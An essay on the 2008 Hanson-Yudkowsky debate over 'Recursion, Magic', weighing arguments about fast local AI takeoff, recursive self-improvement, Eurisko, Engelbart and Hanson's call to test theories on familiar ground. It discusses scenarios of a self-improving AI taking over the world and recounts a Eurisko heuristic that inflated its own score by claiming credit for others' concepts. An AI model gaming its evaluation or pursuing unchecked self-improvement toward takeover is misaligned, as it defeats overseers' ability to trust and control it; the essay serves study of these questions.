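# Yudkowsky's "Recursion, Magic" argument and Hanson's objection that it cannot be tested

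## The 2008 debate and the ideas it started from

"Recursion, Magic" is a post that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published on 25 November 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky argued that a mind able to improve itself would advance in jumps, partly because it would find methods that less intelligent observers cannot foresee. Hanson answered, mostly in other posts, that such claims rest on ideas nobody has tried out where evidence is plentiful. His own word was "untested", which is a milder charge than "untestable", a later shorthand for his objection.

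Hanson taught economics at George Mason University and had earlier spent nine years as a computer researcher. Yudkowsky worked at the nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on how to build an AI whose goals would be good for people. The two had been arguing about how to forecast AI since at least October 2005, when they traded messages on a mailing list. They resumed in June 2008, after Hanson posted a forecast drawn from past jumps in economic growth. They then debated at length from mid-November to mid-December, with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller.

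The posts are now easiest to read in Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), a book of some 730 pages in which "Recursion, Magic" is chapter 22. According to MIRI's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate is now available as an eBook* (2013), the book also includes some later material: the transcript of a 2011 in-person debate, a summary by Kaj Sotala and a technical report by Yudkowsky. Selected comments by the two men follow many of the chapters and include some of Hanson's most useful replies.

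### A fast and local takeoff

"Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for a hard takeoff. He defined it on 1 December 2008, in *Recursive Self-Improvement* (chapter 33), as a fast, local increase in an AI's capability. By "fast" he meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. By "foom" he meant that the AI becomes "way the hell smarter than anything else around", able to deliver in a short time technology that would take humans decades, probably including full-scale molecular nanotechnology. "Local" means that one system improves this much and the rest of the world does not keep pace.

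Speed turned out to be the more flexible part of this definition. In December Hanson summarized the claim as a single AI growing from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world within roughly a week. Yudkowsky replied in *What I Think, If Not Why* (chapter 54) that his core argument did not depend on one-week speed and would still hold if the foom took two years. He had already noticed that most critics attacked "fast" while Hanson attacked "local". Hanson had little basis for objecting to speed itself, since he also forecast explosive growth, but across a whole economy.

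In *Setting the Stage* (chapter 6), on 18 November, Hanson gave less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would "suddenly and without warning" go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He thought Yudkowsky would put the chance above 10%. In the reply that follows the chapter, Yudkowsky does not address this estimate. He only corrects an attribution, crediting I. J. Good with the suggestion that a smart mind making itself smarter could set off an "intelligence explosion".

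Hanson thought the first human-level machines were more likely to be emulations than hand-coded AIs. Emulations are computer copies of particular human brains, scanned cell by cell, and he guessed that they were two to six decades away. Haggstrom (2013), a Swedish mathematician, describes the two scenarios in a blog post about the book. In Hanson's, people copy minds cheaply, and the labour market and the economy change very quickly. Yudkowsky gave more weight to a scenario in which an AI builds a smarter AI, and so on, until within weeks or even hours one of them can take over the world.

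Hanson also listed what he and Yudkowsky agreed on: machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, its impact and risk would be almost without precedent, and somebody should be working on how to make it friendly. Agreeing with Hanson on the odds is therefore not a reason to ignore the subject.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson bases his forecast on what psychologists call the outside view, which means predicting a case from the record of similar past cases. The standard example is scheduling a project. People who plan a project step by step tend to be too optimistic, and they estimate more accurately when they ask how long similar projects took.

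The cases Hanson considers similar to the future of AI are the rare occasions when growth sped up. He counts perhaps four: the arrival of animal brains about 600 million years ago, of humans about 2 million years ago, of farming about 10,000 years ago and of industry about 200 years ago. After each, growth settled into what he calls a growth mode, a long period with a steady doubling time. He gave the figures for the last three in *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum in June 2008.

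| Growth mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the mode before | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | (speculative) | 9 |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250-fold | 7 |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60-fold | 10 so far |

If the pattern holds once more, he wrote, the world economy would soon take between a week and a month to double. Dividing fifteen years by his multipliers of 60 and 250 gives doubling times of three months and about three weeks, so his published range is somewhat faster than his own multipliers imply. The difference does not affect the debate, since the economy would double several times a year either way.

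The date of the next jump is even less certain. It is already overdue if each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings, but it would come around 2075 if industry lasts for the 16 doublings Hanson assigns to the era of growing brains. Hanson acknowledged that these estimates rest on little evidence. He said that the transitions before farming are speculative, and that it would be foolish to expect every pattern to continue but also foolish to ignore the existing ones.

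Hanson argued that improving one part usually does little for the whole, so an invention confined to one sector, even radical nanotechnology, could not speed up everything. Human time and attention, however, go into almost everything, and wages take about two-thirds of income in rich countries. Machines that could do most mental work would therefore be enough to start a new growth mode, even if they were no smarter than people. He also thought most improvements come from the many people who build and use things rather than from research laboratories, so he expected large systems to improve smoothly. This bears on "local" because one project has little chance of getting far ahead of the rest if progress is the sum of many small gains made across an economy.

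### Yudkowsky's weak inside view

Yudkowsky's objection to the list of cases dates from a 2005 exchange, which Hanson (2005) quotes and answers in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*. Yudkowsky held that an outside view works when one can look up what happened the last dozen times someone tried pretty much the same thing. But if the forecaster has to invent the class of "similar" cases, he argued, the answer the forecaster already has in mind will shape the class. Hanson replied that one can do statistics on any set of cases, and that inside views (forecasts from the particulars of the case at hand) are so often bad that "even a crude outside view is typically a big improvement".

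In June 2008 Yudkowsky turned the complaint into a dialogue, *The Outside View's Domain*, in which Plato argues that since waking follows sleep, life must follow death. His opponent asks why life is not more like a candle, which burns down and does not light again. Yudkowsky's point was that people with rival lists of similar cases cannot settle which list is right, while people who disagree about how a thing works can at least make predictions that can be checked against events. Hanson answered in *Parsing The Parable* that he had never claimed the outside view always wins. He thought the inside and outside views were "typically of roughly comparable value", and pointed out that uncertainty hurts the inside view too, because the forecaster must then guess more about how the thing works.

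By November Yudkowsky had a fuller scheme. *The Weak Inside View* (chapter 5) sorts problems by what the forecaster knows about their causes:

- Where every part behaves predictably, one can calculate a result nobody has ever seen. Engineers plotted the path of the first moon rocket before its launch. He calls this the strong inside view.
- Where many past cases share the same causes, and people are prone to optimism and unforeseen trouble, the outside view does better.
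- Where the causes themselves change, the outside view fails, and what remains is the weak inside view: one pictures the causal process and draws loose, qualitative conclusions, and only where the support is lopsided.

Yudkowsky's example is Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip. Extending the curve from 2008 to 2015 is reasonable, he says, since nothing underlying it has to change. But the engineers who produce the curve think at the speed of human neurons. If minds that ran a million times faster replaced them, progress ought to speed up. He does not claim to know by how much, or along what sort of curve. He admits that it had never occurred to him that his view should yield numbers until Hanson suggested comparing it with past growth rates.

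An example from the June posts shows their disagreement more clearly. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* (chapter 11), Yudkowsky says he could believe that the economy would double every seven years or so if the next big invention were a series of drugs that each added five IQ points. If it were instead an AI rewriting its own code, he would expect something far faster than a monthly doubling. He thought that forecasting a monthly doubling in both cases treated the growth curve as more fundamental than its causes. Hanson replied that his estimate was unconditional, since he did not know which invention would come next, and that he had never said all of them would bring the same growth rate. This is a fair defence of the estimate, but in making it Hanson concedes part of Yudkowsky's point, because an average over unknown inventions is little help in predicting what a self-improving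 AI would do if one appeared.

Yudkowsky ended his November post by asking Hanson how surprised he would be if the series of growth modes didn't continue. Hanson gave a probability of 1/4 to 1/2 that it would fail to continue roughly as before, which he described as "one or two bits of surprise" (one bit is the surprise of a coin landing heads, and two bits that of two heads in a row).

That reply deserves more attention than it got. Hanson gives up to even odds that his trend will break, so he cannot get a figure below 1% from the trend alone. A break need not mean a hard takeoff, since growth might also stall or speed up by less, but he still needs another reason to put the odds that low. His reason comes from what economists know about innovation. In *Setting the Stage*, he writes that he relies most heavily on ideas from people who study economic growth. Retellings of the debate focus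 mostly on the growth modes, but his case depends on them less than one might think.

### Cascades, cycles and insight

On 24 November Yudkowsky began to set out his own causal account. It included five sources of discontinuity, meaning jumps one would not expect from earlier trends. He covered three of them in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), chapter 20 of the book, and left recursion and magic for the next day.

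In a cascade, one development leads to another. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA and diverged only a few million years ago, yet their abilities differ enormously. Yudkowsky guesses that skill at modelling other minds led to better self-modelling, then to language, then to politics, which rewarded cleverness still more. Natural selection need not have sped up at any point for this to happen. In his phrase, it "fell up the stairs". His other example is farming, which led to regular trade, then to records of debt, and then to writing, while food surpluses and cities let some people spend their whole lives on one subject.

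Yudkowsky admitted that his story of human evolution was a guess from a sample of one, and that predicting which things will cascade looked very hard. Hanson accepted that writing was part of the changes around farming but thought it historically implausible as the main cause of faster growth. He thought specialisation was a better candidate, though its role was still hard to discern.

A cycle is a cascade that repeats, with the output of each round feeding the next. Yudkowsky's example is the first nuclear reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium that Enrico Fermi's team built at the University of Chicago. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of new fissions that each fission sets off. After *n* rounds, a chain has *k*ⁿ times its starting size, so it grows if *k* is above 1 and shrinks if *k*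 is below 1.

Fermi calculated that the pile would reach *k* = 1 between its 56th and 57th layers. On 2 December 1942, with layer 57 in place, his team drew out the last control rod in stages. Each time, the radiation rose and then levelled off, as Fermi had said it would. In the afternoon he ordered the rod out another twelve inches and announced that this time the trace would keep climbing, which it did. With *k* now at 1.0006, the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. Fermi let the pile run for 28 minutes, long enough for fourteen doublings, or a rise of about 16,000-fold.

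At *k* = 0.9994 a chain reaction halves about every 1,150 rounds and eventually dies out. At 1.0006, which is only about 0.1 percent higher, it doubles about every 1,150 rounds. Yudkowsky argues that a process can be continuous underneath and still change its behaviour completely at a threshold, and that someone who expected 57 layers to act much like 56 would have been badly wrong.

For AI, *k* becomes the average number of further improvements that each improvement sets off. Yudkowsky calls the analogy inexact. All fissions are alike, but nobody can apply the same software improvement to the same line of code twice, so a self-improving AI would not grow along a smooth curve that one could calculate beforehand. He does not mention that *k* being above 1 determines only that growth continues. The speed of growth depends on how far *k* is above 1 and how long each round takes, and a hard takeoff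 needs both to be favourable.

A commenter called Tyrrell raised a sharper objection under the original post, writing that the Fermi story establishes nothing Hanson would dispute. He added that Fermi knew what was coming because he had a well-tested theory and did the calculation, which makes him more like Hanson than like Yudkowsky. Another reader answered that Hanson had no such theory either, only a rough trend drawn from a handful of historical events, but agreed that Yudkowsky had yet to produce a quantitative model. Both commenters seem right. The pile proves that thresholds of this kind exist, but in 2008 nobody had measured *k* for an AI or could say how many layers were still to go.

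Insight, the last of the three, is Yudkowsky's term for knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did for physics. Evolution mostly lacks it. He imagines creatures that evolve the ability to add five to a number, and later to add six to odd numbers, but never evolve general addition because the special cases already cover most of the sums they encounter. The closest evolution comes is something like the ribosome, the part of the cell that assembles proteins, which could make far more kinds of protein than it was making when it first evolved. Insights often cascade but do not quite cycle, since nobody can repeat Newton's steps to get a calculus twice as powerful. Yudkowsky concluded that programmers with real insight into intelligence might suddenly pull ahead of those without it, and that an AI's own growth would jump when it became able to do AI theory.

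In the same post, Yudkowsky remarked that economists treat discovery as a black box, and invited correction. Hanson and another commenter quickly pointed him to the large literature on "endogenous growth", which studies where new ideas come from, and he took the remark back. Hanson's more damaging comment was that insights differ enormously in how many problems they help with, and probably follow something like a power law, with a great many small ones and a few large ones. A single project could leap ahead by finding one of the large ones. But if most of what makes a mind work comes from small insights, the project would need thousands of them, and other people would be finding them too.

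## Yudkowsky's case: self-improvement and methods nobody foresees

Even if most insights are small, a mind that gets better at finding them could still pull ahead. This is roughly what Yudkowsky meant by recursion, the fourth item on his list, in which an improvement raises a system's own ability to make further improvements. He called it probably the most difficult part of the topic. There are many cascades in history, and the economy runs on cycles of reinvestment, but people have almost no experience of redesigning their own brains.

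### A compiler that compiles itself

Yudkowsky starts with an example of self-improvement that stops after one round instead of accelerating. A compiler translates the code programmers write into instructions a machine can run, and an optimizing compiler also makes the resulting program run faster. If an optimizing compiler is written in the language it compiles, it can be run on itself to produce a faster compiler. Running the faster version on itself brings no further gain. An optimizing compiler must not change what a program computes, so the faster version finds the same speed-ups as the original.

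He then points out a flaw in this reasoning. Suppose there are more possible speed-ups than the compiler has time to look for. A faster compiler would get further through the search and find more of them. Say the first round makes it 20% faster, and assume (unrealistically, as he says) that gains stay in proportion to the searching done. The extra 20% of speed then buys a fifth of the first gain, or 4%, which in turn buys 0.8%, and so on:

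0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 + ... = 0.2 / (1 − 0.2) = 0.25

The compiler is 20% faster after one round, 24% after two and 24.8% after three, but never more than 25% faster. Each gain is a fifth of the one before, so *k*, in the terms of Fermi's pile, is 0.2. If the first gain were 50% and each later gain were half the one before, the compiler would end up twice as fast. The speedup has a ceiling unless the gains stop shrinking.

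Nobody knows how much more capable than a compiler an AI would have to be for a takeoff. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) placed the threshold somewhere between an improved optimizing compiler and a fast, parallel machine equivalent of the mathematician John von Neumann. He said that he based this very wide range mostly on ignorance.

### Why Eurisko stalled

His next example, Eurisko, came much closer to real self-improvement. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote the program, and in 2008 Yudkowsky thought it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built.

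Eurisko grew out of an earlier program called AM, the Automated Mathematician. According to Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, Lenat gave AM 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "look for examples of a new concept". AM got as far as multiplication and prime numbers. After about 200 discoveries, the share of its new concepts that were any good fell from 62.5% to under 10%. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, attributed this decline to AM's inability to find powerful new heuristics for the fields it had opened up.

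So Lenat decided to let a program work on its own heuristics, which proved much harder than he expected. He reported in *EURISKO* (1983) that the usual ways of modifying code almost always turned a good heuristic into a useless one. He solved this problem with a new language that split each heuristic into dozens of labelled slots for its conditions, actions and other properties. A small change to a slot usually produced another rule that made sense. Yudkowsky gives the example of a rule for investigating extreme cases, which Eurisko changed into one for investigating cases close to extremes. The program could also use its rules for changing rules to change those same rules.

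Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game in which players design a fleet on a budget of a trillion credits. Lenat entered 146 concepts from the game and left the program running at night, through some 10,000 simulated battles. Most human players built about 20 agile, lightly armoured ships. Eurisko's fleet had 96, mostly slow and heavily armoured. In its first tournament battle, in 1981, it lost 50 ships and sank 19 of its opponent's 20. It won the tournament again in 1982 under new rules, and the organisers then told Lenat that they would end the tournaments if it won a third time. Yudkowsky calls Eurisko the world champion, but Johnson describes a national title. Lenat had removed mistakes and encouraged promising ideas along the way, and he gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%.

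Yudkowsky wrote that Eurisko then "ran out of steam". Its improvements did not lead to enough new ones, even with Lenat helping to prune its heuristics. Yudkowsky attributed this to a lack of insight, because the program changed itself either blindly, as evolution does, or by following simple procedures.

Yudkowsky also called Eurisko "a cycle more closed than anything that had ever existed", but Lenat's paper describes a more limited program. Lenat had stored Eurisko's control structure where the program could modify it, but every attempt to do so produced bugs. In practice, Eurisko could rewrite its heuristics but not the control structure that ran them. Its scoring was also fallible. Johnson describes a new heuristic that did nothing useful but kept raising its own worth score by finding the most highly rated new concepts and entering its own name as their creator. A program that improves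 itself has to tell real improvements from false ones, and Eurisko sometimes needed Lenat to do that.

Hanson complained that Yudkowsky had speculated about why Eurisko stalled, and had written that Lenat was now wasting his life on a project called Cyc, without mentioning that Lenat had his own explanation and had started Cyc because of it. Lenat had concluded that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little, so Cyc's staff were entering knowledge by hand until the system knew enough to read and learn for itself. Yudkowsky replied with the titles of five of his old posts. On 1 December, in *I Heart Cyc* (chapter 31), Hanson argued that anyone who thinks Lenat built the best AI system ever should seriously consider the lesson Lenat drew from it. He added that if a mind's design matters less than what it knows, a takeoff driven by better design is less likely.

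This time Yudkowsky answered at length, but about Cyc. He proposed replacing all the English names in a program with random strings to see what it could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play exactly as before, while Cyc would be left with a few simple mathematical objects. Hanson replied that the same swap would also destroy a person's ability to hold a conversation. Neither point settles why Eurisko stalled, because Cyc could be a poor way to give a machine knowledge even if Eurisko stalled for lack of knowledge. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, concluded from Lenat's work that a discovery program must keep the form in which it writes its ideas closely tied to what they mean. Eurisko is a single case, and its stalling is consistent with all of these explanations.

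### Engelbart and UberTool

Hanson had opened the November debate with an imaginary company, UberTool Corp, that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself and repeat the process until its costs are so low that it can "take over the world" by dominating most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. Bursts of mutual improvement do happen, he wrote, but they usually run out quickly.

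Hanson thought Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart proposed that people use computers to build better tools for thinking, including tools for building tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. A few years later he lost most of his funding and the team dispersed. Hanson wrote that the team's tools do not seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving those tools. He doubted that a trip to the future to see modern software would have helped much, since the team would still have lacked the many small insights of other builders and users. He asked why an AI that does the same thing as UberTool is a reasonable scenario if UberTool is not.

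Yudkowsky's answer in "Recursion, Magic" is that a computer mouse "isn't recursive enough". To explain this he sorts the causes of any human achievement into five levels:

1. Metacognitive: the process that built the mind, which for people is evolution.
2. Cognitive: the brain's own algorithms, which work out of their owner's sight.
3. Metaknowledge: knowing how to find things out, as in science.
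4. Knowledge: how gravity works, or how much weight steel can support.
5. Object level: a particular problem, such as building a bridge.

Changes near the top have larger effects, because everything below depends on them. Engelbart's tools did not change the top two levels. Yudkowsky wrote that if each click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by one point, "we would have had a situation on our hands". He gave a parallel example for an AI a few days later, in chapter 33. Suppose someone asks an AI to write a better algorithm for storing memories, and the AI itself uses the old one. It can then install the new algorithm in itself. By solving a problem at the fifth level, it has taken over the job that evolution does at the first.

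Hanson was not persuaded. He asked whether Yudkowsky thought, as the post suggested, that modern computer tools made an office worker only 10% more productive. He added that many innovations have widened the range of things people can usefully change, and that each made further growth easier, though the growth rate has rarely gone up. He asked, "Why aren't all these changes 'recursive'?" and why the word should be reserved for changes to mental architecture.

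Yudkowsky replied the next day in *Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive* (chapter 24). A takeoff depends on how much of each gain goes into making further gains, and he thought that with Engelbart's tools it was very little, for two reasons. The first is that the hard part of intellectual work happens in the brain, which software doesn't change. If Engelbart overestimated by a factor of ten how much of the work of writing is fighting the typewriter, then the 20% improvement he expects from a word processor is really 2%. The second is that most of the advances a small team uses come from outside it. If the team creates only 1% of them, a 50% boost to its own work speeds up its overall progress by 0.5%.

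All these figures are illustrations, and Yudkowsky admitted to reading heavily between the lines of a single Engelbart paper. But he explains in his reply how Engelbart could fail and an AI succeed, which is what Hanson had asked for. The second reason is awkward for Yudkowsky because it applies to a young AI project as much as to Engelbart's laboratory. He says a tool that was itself a mind would be different, if it could take over more and more of the work done outside the project. Until it does, the project gets most of its progress from everyone else, so it is hard to see how it gets far ahead.

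On 5 December, with the two men still arguing about the word "recursive", Yudkowsky tried to define it in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (chapter 41). In his example, a man who earns $100,000 a year buys a bond that pays him $500 a year. His income rises to $100,500 and stays there, much as a compiler speeds itself up only once. If he instead keeps reinvesting the payments, his money grows exponentially. Yudkowsky replaces *y* = *f*(*t*), where progress depends on elapsed time, with d*y*/d*t* = *f*(*y*), where the rate of progress depends on the progress already made.

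He also suggested a test in which one changes the output of a process and sees how much its speed responds. Intel's engineers use computers to design chips, but he guessed that giving them machines from ten years in the future would shorten the doubling time of Moore's law only from 18 months to about 17. If the engineers were instead software running on their own chips, the first doubling would take 18 months, the next nine, the next four and a half, and on paper infinitely many doublings would fit into three years. Yudkowsky stressed that this was not realistic and that physical limits would intervene.

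In the comments collected by Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson objects that the model leaves out things that even the simplest standard growth models include. He also says he cannot tell where Yudkowsky draws the line between a "tremendous" influence and a "fractional" one. A further weakness is that the formula can turn slowing progress into accelerating progress without any evidence about AI. For example, *y* = √*t* slows over time, but replacing it with d*y*/d*t* = √*y* makes *y* grow roughly as *t*²/4, which speeds up. The formula shows what follows if a mind's progress feeds back into its speed in this way, but Hanson was asking whether a real mind's progress would.

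### The argument from magic

Magic, the last item on the list, takes up only a few paragraphs at the end of the post. The argument can be set out like this:

1. People have often achieved what their ancestors thought impossible. Turning lead into gold is one example. Victorians asked about the future would have talked of flying machines and gigantic engines, but hardly of nanotechnology.
2. Everyone involved had a human mind, in the eleventh century as in the twentieth.
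3. Different kinds of mind can be much further apart. A gun is to a wolf something stranger still.
4. A mind smarter than its observers, and trying to improve itself, will look for faster ways to do so than they can imagine.

Yudkowsky concludes that if such a mind improves faster than people thought possible, they have no right to complain, because they should have expected "a significant probability of being surprised". He does not forecast any particular invention, such as nanotechnology, and could hardly do so, since a feat he can name in advance is not magic in his sense.

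The first premise relies only on cases where people achieved something once thought impossible. A fair record would also include the failures. People have tried for centuries to build perpetual motion machines, and physics now gives better reasons than ever to think such machines are impossible. Still, the argument concludes only that there is a significant probability of surprise, and the successes are enough to support that.

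Showing that a self-improving mind would improve quickly is harder than showing that it would surprise us. The unknown contains obstacles as well as shortcuts, so the mind might equally surprise everyone by getting stuck. "Recursion, Magic" briefly answers that the mind is searching for shortcuts. Yudkowsky expanded on this in 2013 in a section called "Returns on Unknown Unknowns". He conceded that discoveries can be bad news, such as the finding, unknown to nineteenth-century physicists, that nothing can travel faster than light. But he argued that an intelligent agent chooses among the possibilities it finds. If the true laws of physics allowed a contract that costs a penny and can lose a quadrillion dollars, a superintelligence would not buy it.

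A mind can gain from trying methods that are worth nothing on average, because it can keep the ones that help and drop the rest. Suppose it tries ten unfamiliar methods, each independently as likely to do harm as good. The chance that at least one helps is 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or about 99.9%.

That works only if the mind can test methods without much time or computation and recognise the good ones, and Eurisko's credit-taking heuristic shows how recognising them can go wrong. Some obstacles also affect every method. If each gain in intelligence is much harder to find than the one before, whatever the method, having more methods to choose from helps little. Selection is a good reason to think that a smarter mind would beat its observers' best plan, but it doesn't show that the mind would do well enough for a hard takeoff.

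Yudkowsky was uneasy about the argument. He wrote that it "seems like it ought to be impossible to defeat", and that an argument nothing can defeat is insensitive to reality. He did not know how people in a world without such hidden returns could find out that there were none. He therefore put the section at the end of his case and said that the rest should stand without it.

Yudkowsky did find one kind of evidence against some forms of magic. If faster-than-light travel were possible, it would be much harder to explain why no aliens have arrived, and if people could travel back in time, the present would probably be full of time travellers. The same reasoning applies to any feat that many civilisations could have performed where others would see it. Other civilisations would not see a mind rewriting itself in a laboratory, so we can infer little from the absence of visible aliens about the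 kind of magic a takeoff would need.

### Predicting the win but not the moves

Yudkowsky had argued earlier in 2008, in *Expected Creative Surprises*, that one can predict how well a mind will do without foreseeing its methods. The passage on magic links to this post. Yudkowsky is a weak chess player and cannot say where Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, will move next. He can only give each legal move a probability. If a computer picked its moves at random with exactly those probabilities, he would be just as uncertain about its next move as about Kasparov's. Yet he would easily beat the computer and lose badly to Kasparov. A move he thought unlikely is probably a blunder if the computer makes it, but if Kasparov makes it, he has probably seen something that Yudkowsky missed.

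In the companion post *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky explains what such a forecast requires. "Kasparov will win" is testable because a vast number of final positions would prove it false. To predict the win, a forecaster must know Kasparov's goal and believe he is good enough to reach it. Yudkowsky compares this to being driven to the airport in a strange city. The passenger cannot predict a single turn but can still predict the arrival, as long as the driver wants to get there, plans well and knows the roads.

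The comparison applies to a common objection to a takeoff, that nobody can say how an AI would achieve one. Nobody could have listed Kasparov's moves in advance either. The aim is known in both cases, since Kasparov was trying to win and the mind Yudkowsky describes is trying to improve itself.

The analogy is weaker on whether the aim can be reached. Kasparov had won many games before anyone bet on his next one, and the passenger knows that there is an airport and that roads lead to it. But nobody knows whether there is a quick route from a modest AI to a vastly superior one, and great skill doesn't help where there is no route. Even Kasparov cannot save a game in which checkmate is unavoidable. Improvement also comes in degrees, unlike a win at chess, so someone can be confident that a smarter mind would improve itself somehow without knowing whether it would take a week or thirty years.

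The chess example also starts with a player who is already stronger than the forecaster, but a self-improving AI might not be stronger at first. In 2013 Yudkowsky thought it quite possible that a takeoff would begin with a system less intelligent than human computer scientists that compensated by trying far more changes. People might be able to understand its early steps. Magic could speed up the takeoff once the system had surpassed the people watching it, but recursion would have to get it to that point.

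## Hanson's case: ideas about the far future need testing on familiar ground

Hanson never answered the argument from magic directly. His comments under "Recursion, Magic", as Hanson and Yudkowsky print them, are about Engelbart's tools, the word "recursive" and Eurisko. He did not address the argument in his closing post of December 2008, in the 2011 debate or in the summaries he wrote afterwards.

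A reader of the original post objected, as one might have expected Hanson to, that the success of some "impossible" feats proves little, because people are poor at predicting which ones will succeed. The reader added that crackpots everywhere appeal to the same successes. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who claimed only a significant probability of surprise, but it does mean that past surprises are no reason to expect a hard takeoff in particular.

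Hanson came closest to the subject in 2011, when an audience member asked whether a room-sized object brought back from a thousand years in the future could take over the world. Hanson had "no doubt of that". Yudkowsky then asked about an object the size of the phone he was holding, and Hanson said "Probably". So Hanson accepted that unknown technology could overwhelm the present world, but he doubted that one team would develop it alone, through "one magic innovation that jumps you there all at once".

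Hanson had made a related point in *What Core Argument?* (chapter 53). Yudkowsky had stressed that the human brain is slow and badly designed, and that most possible minds would be much more extreme. Hanson compared himself to the woman in a Monty Python sketch who gives up her liver after hearing how vast the universe is. He agreed that there were probably substantial improvements to find, but said this did not tell him how easily anyone could find many of them quickly. Yudkowsky replied that correcting the brain's visible flaws would be enough to go well past human level. Hanson answered that he can tell a car's bumper is too heavy without knowing how to make a car. The same objection applies to Yudkowsky's "magic", since a large stock of undiscovered methods may still be slow to search.

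### Test near, apply far

Hanson's general objection starts from what he calls abstractions, ways of describing things that keep some features and ignore others. *Abstraction, Not Analogy* (chapter 8) uses the example of a hammer. One needs its length, head mass and recoil to work out how hard it hits, but only needs to know that it is long and conducts electricity to see that nobody should hold it up in a lightning storm. A hammer may resemble a mask as a wall decoration, but that resemblance doesn't help in working out how easy it is to carry. Hanson concluded that no description is "deep" or "surface" in itself. He thought research on innovation and economic growth offered the right descriptions for the arrival of machine minds.

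Yudkowsky replied the next day that one should ask where an abstraction comes from. One person might predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because it has killed other people, while another might predict it from what the poison does where nerves meet muscles, without having seen a poisoning. Yudkowsky thought that putting brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI into one class came close to assuming Hanson's conclusion. Hanson answered that thousands of researchers had spent decades testing his abstractions on other growing systems, so they were not an arbitrary list of events.

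This is what Hanson means by vetting, and on 3 December he turned it into a rule in *Test Near, Apply Far* (chapter 36). He wrote that it is "way too easy" to invent theories, so a new one should first prove useful where we know a lot. Someone with a theory of how Newton and Einstein made their great leaps should try it on ordinary insights, which are far more common. Someone who thinks a new kind of matter fills the voids between galaxies should look for it nearby, or try to make some. Hanson gave the same advice about prediction markets, in which people bet on future events. He thought they could forecast the distant future, but should be tested on many similar short-range questions where other methods also made forecasts.

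The fewer cases there are to test a theory against, the more likely it is to fit them all by luck. Suppose we used coin flips to generate a thousand theories about whether growth sped up after certain events. With three events, about 125 of the theories would be right every time. With twenty events, probably none would. The history of life and civilisation offers only a few large transitions, so fitting them is weak evidence for a theory.

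Hanson had already given a psychological reason for caution in *Abstract/Distant Future Bias* (chapter 23), posted the day after "Recursion, Magic". It discusses a *Science* article by the psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope on how people think more abstractly about distant things. In one experiment the article describes, students were more confident that a study would confirm a theory when they expected the study to happen further in the future. Hanson inferred that people are too confident about the far future and rely too much on "trends, theories, and loose abstractions". The warning about trends also applies to his own growth modes. He added that a bias towards a view does not show that the view is wrong.

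Yudkowsky's best reply to the rule was to ask how Hanson would have handled the arrival of human intelligence using only abstractions that someone could have tested beforehand. Hanson said it was hard to know what evidence an observer before that event would have had. He granted that some possible observers "may well not have had enough to do a decent job".

So the rule could have failed at one of the most important events in the history of life. That is a real weakness, but it does little to support an untested theory. An observer with no good way to foresee humans should have been unsure what was coming, and could not have picked the right theory out of the many wrong ones. The same uncertainty makes it harder to justify Hanson's own estimate of a less than 1% chance of a sudden takeover by a single AI.

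### Hanson's test against history

Hanson had tried to test Yudkowsky's ideas five months before "Recursion, Magic". In June 2008 Yudkowsky had written that innovations occasionally change the process that produces innovations, as sex changed evolution, and that "everything proceeds faster from there". In *Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism* (chapter 12), Hanson called this a "new untested" theory. He thought it seemed to predict that the largest jumps in growth came with natural selection and human culture, much smaller ones with cells, sex, writing and science, and still smaller ones with other innovations.

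Hanson looked first at the fossil record. One list of its most dramatic events has the first cells 3.8 billion years ago, threadlike bacteria at 3.5 billion, single cells with a nucleus at 1.8 billion, sex among such cells at 1.1 billion and animals at 0.6 billion. Only cells and sex come from Yudkowsky's second group, and nothing on the list comes from his first. Hanson admitted that the record was poor and concluded only that it did not strongly support the theory. Even that conclusion may give the test too much weight, because the first group could hardly have shown up in the record. Natural selection began before there were any cells to fossilise, and culture leaves little trace in bones.

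The more recent evidence is better. Hanson wrote that growth sped up by similar amounts with the arrival of humans, farming and industry, whereas the theory seemed to imply that the first jump should be much the largest. This comparison is also shaky, because he had called the size of that first jump speculative. His stronger argument was that writing could hardly have caused farming, since few people could write and what they wrote did little for crops, and that scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution. Hanson guessed that the key to industry was networks of specialists, which needed a large and dense economy. He drew the lesson that an AI may be able to change its own design and still lack "the wisdom to usefully make such changes".

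Yudkowsky said that Hanson was overinterpreting him, and that farming had not occurred to him as a major innovation. He thought farming mattered mainly because it supported perhaps a hundred times as many people, and that writing came only later. Hanson then asked why, if such changes did not cause the speed-ups of the past, anyone should worry that one will cause a speed-up in the future.

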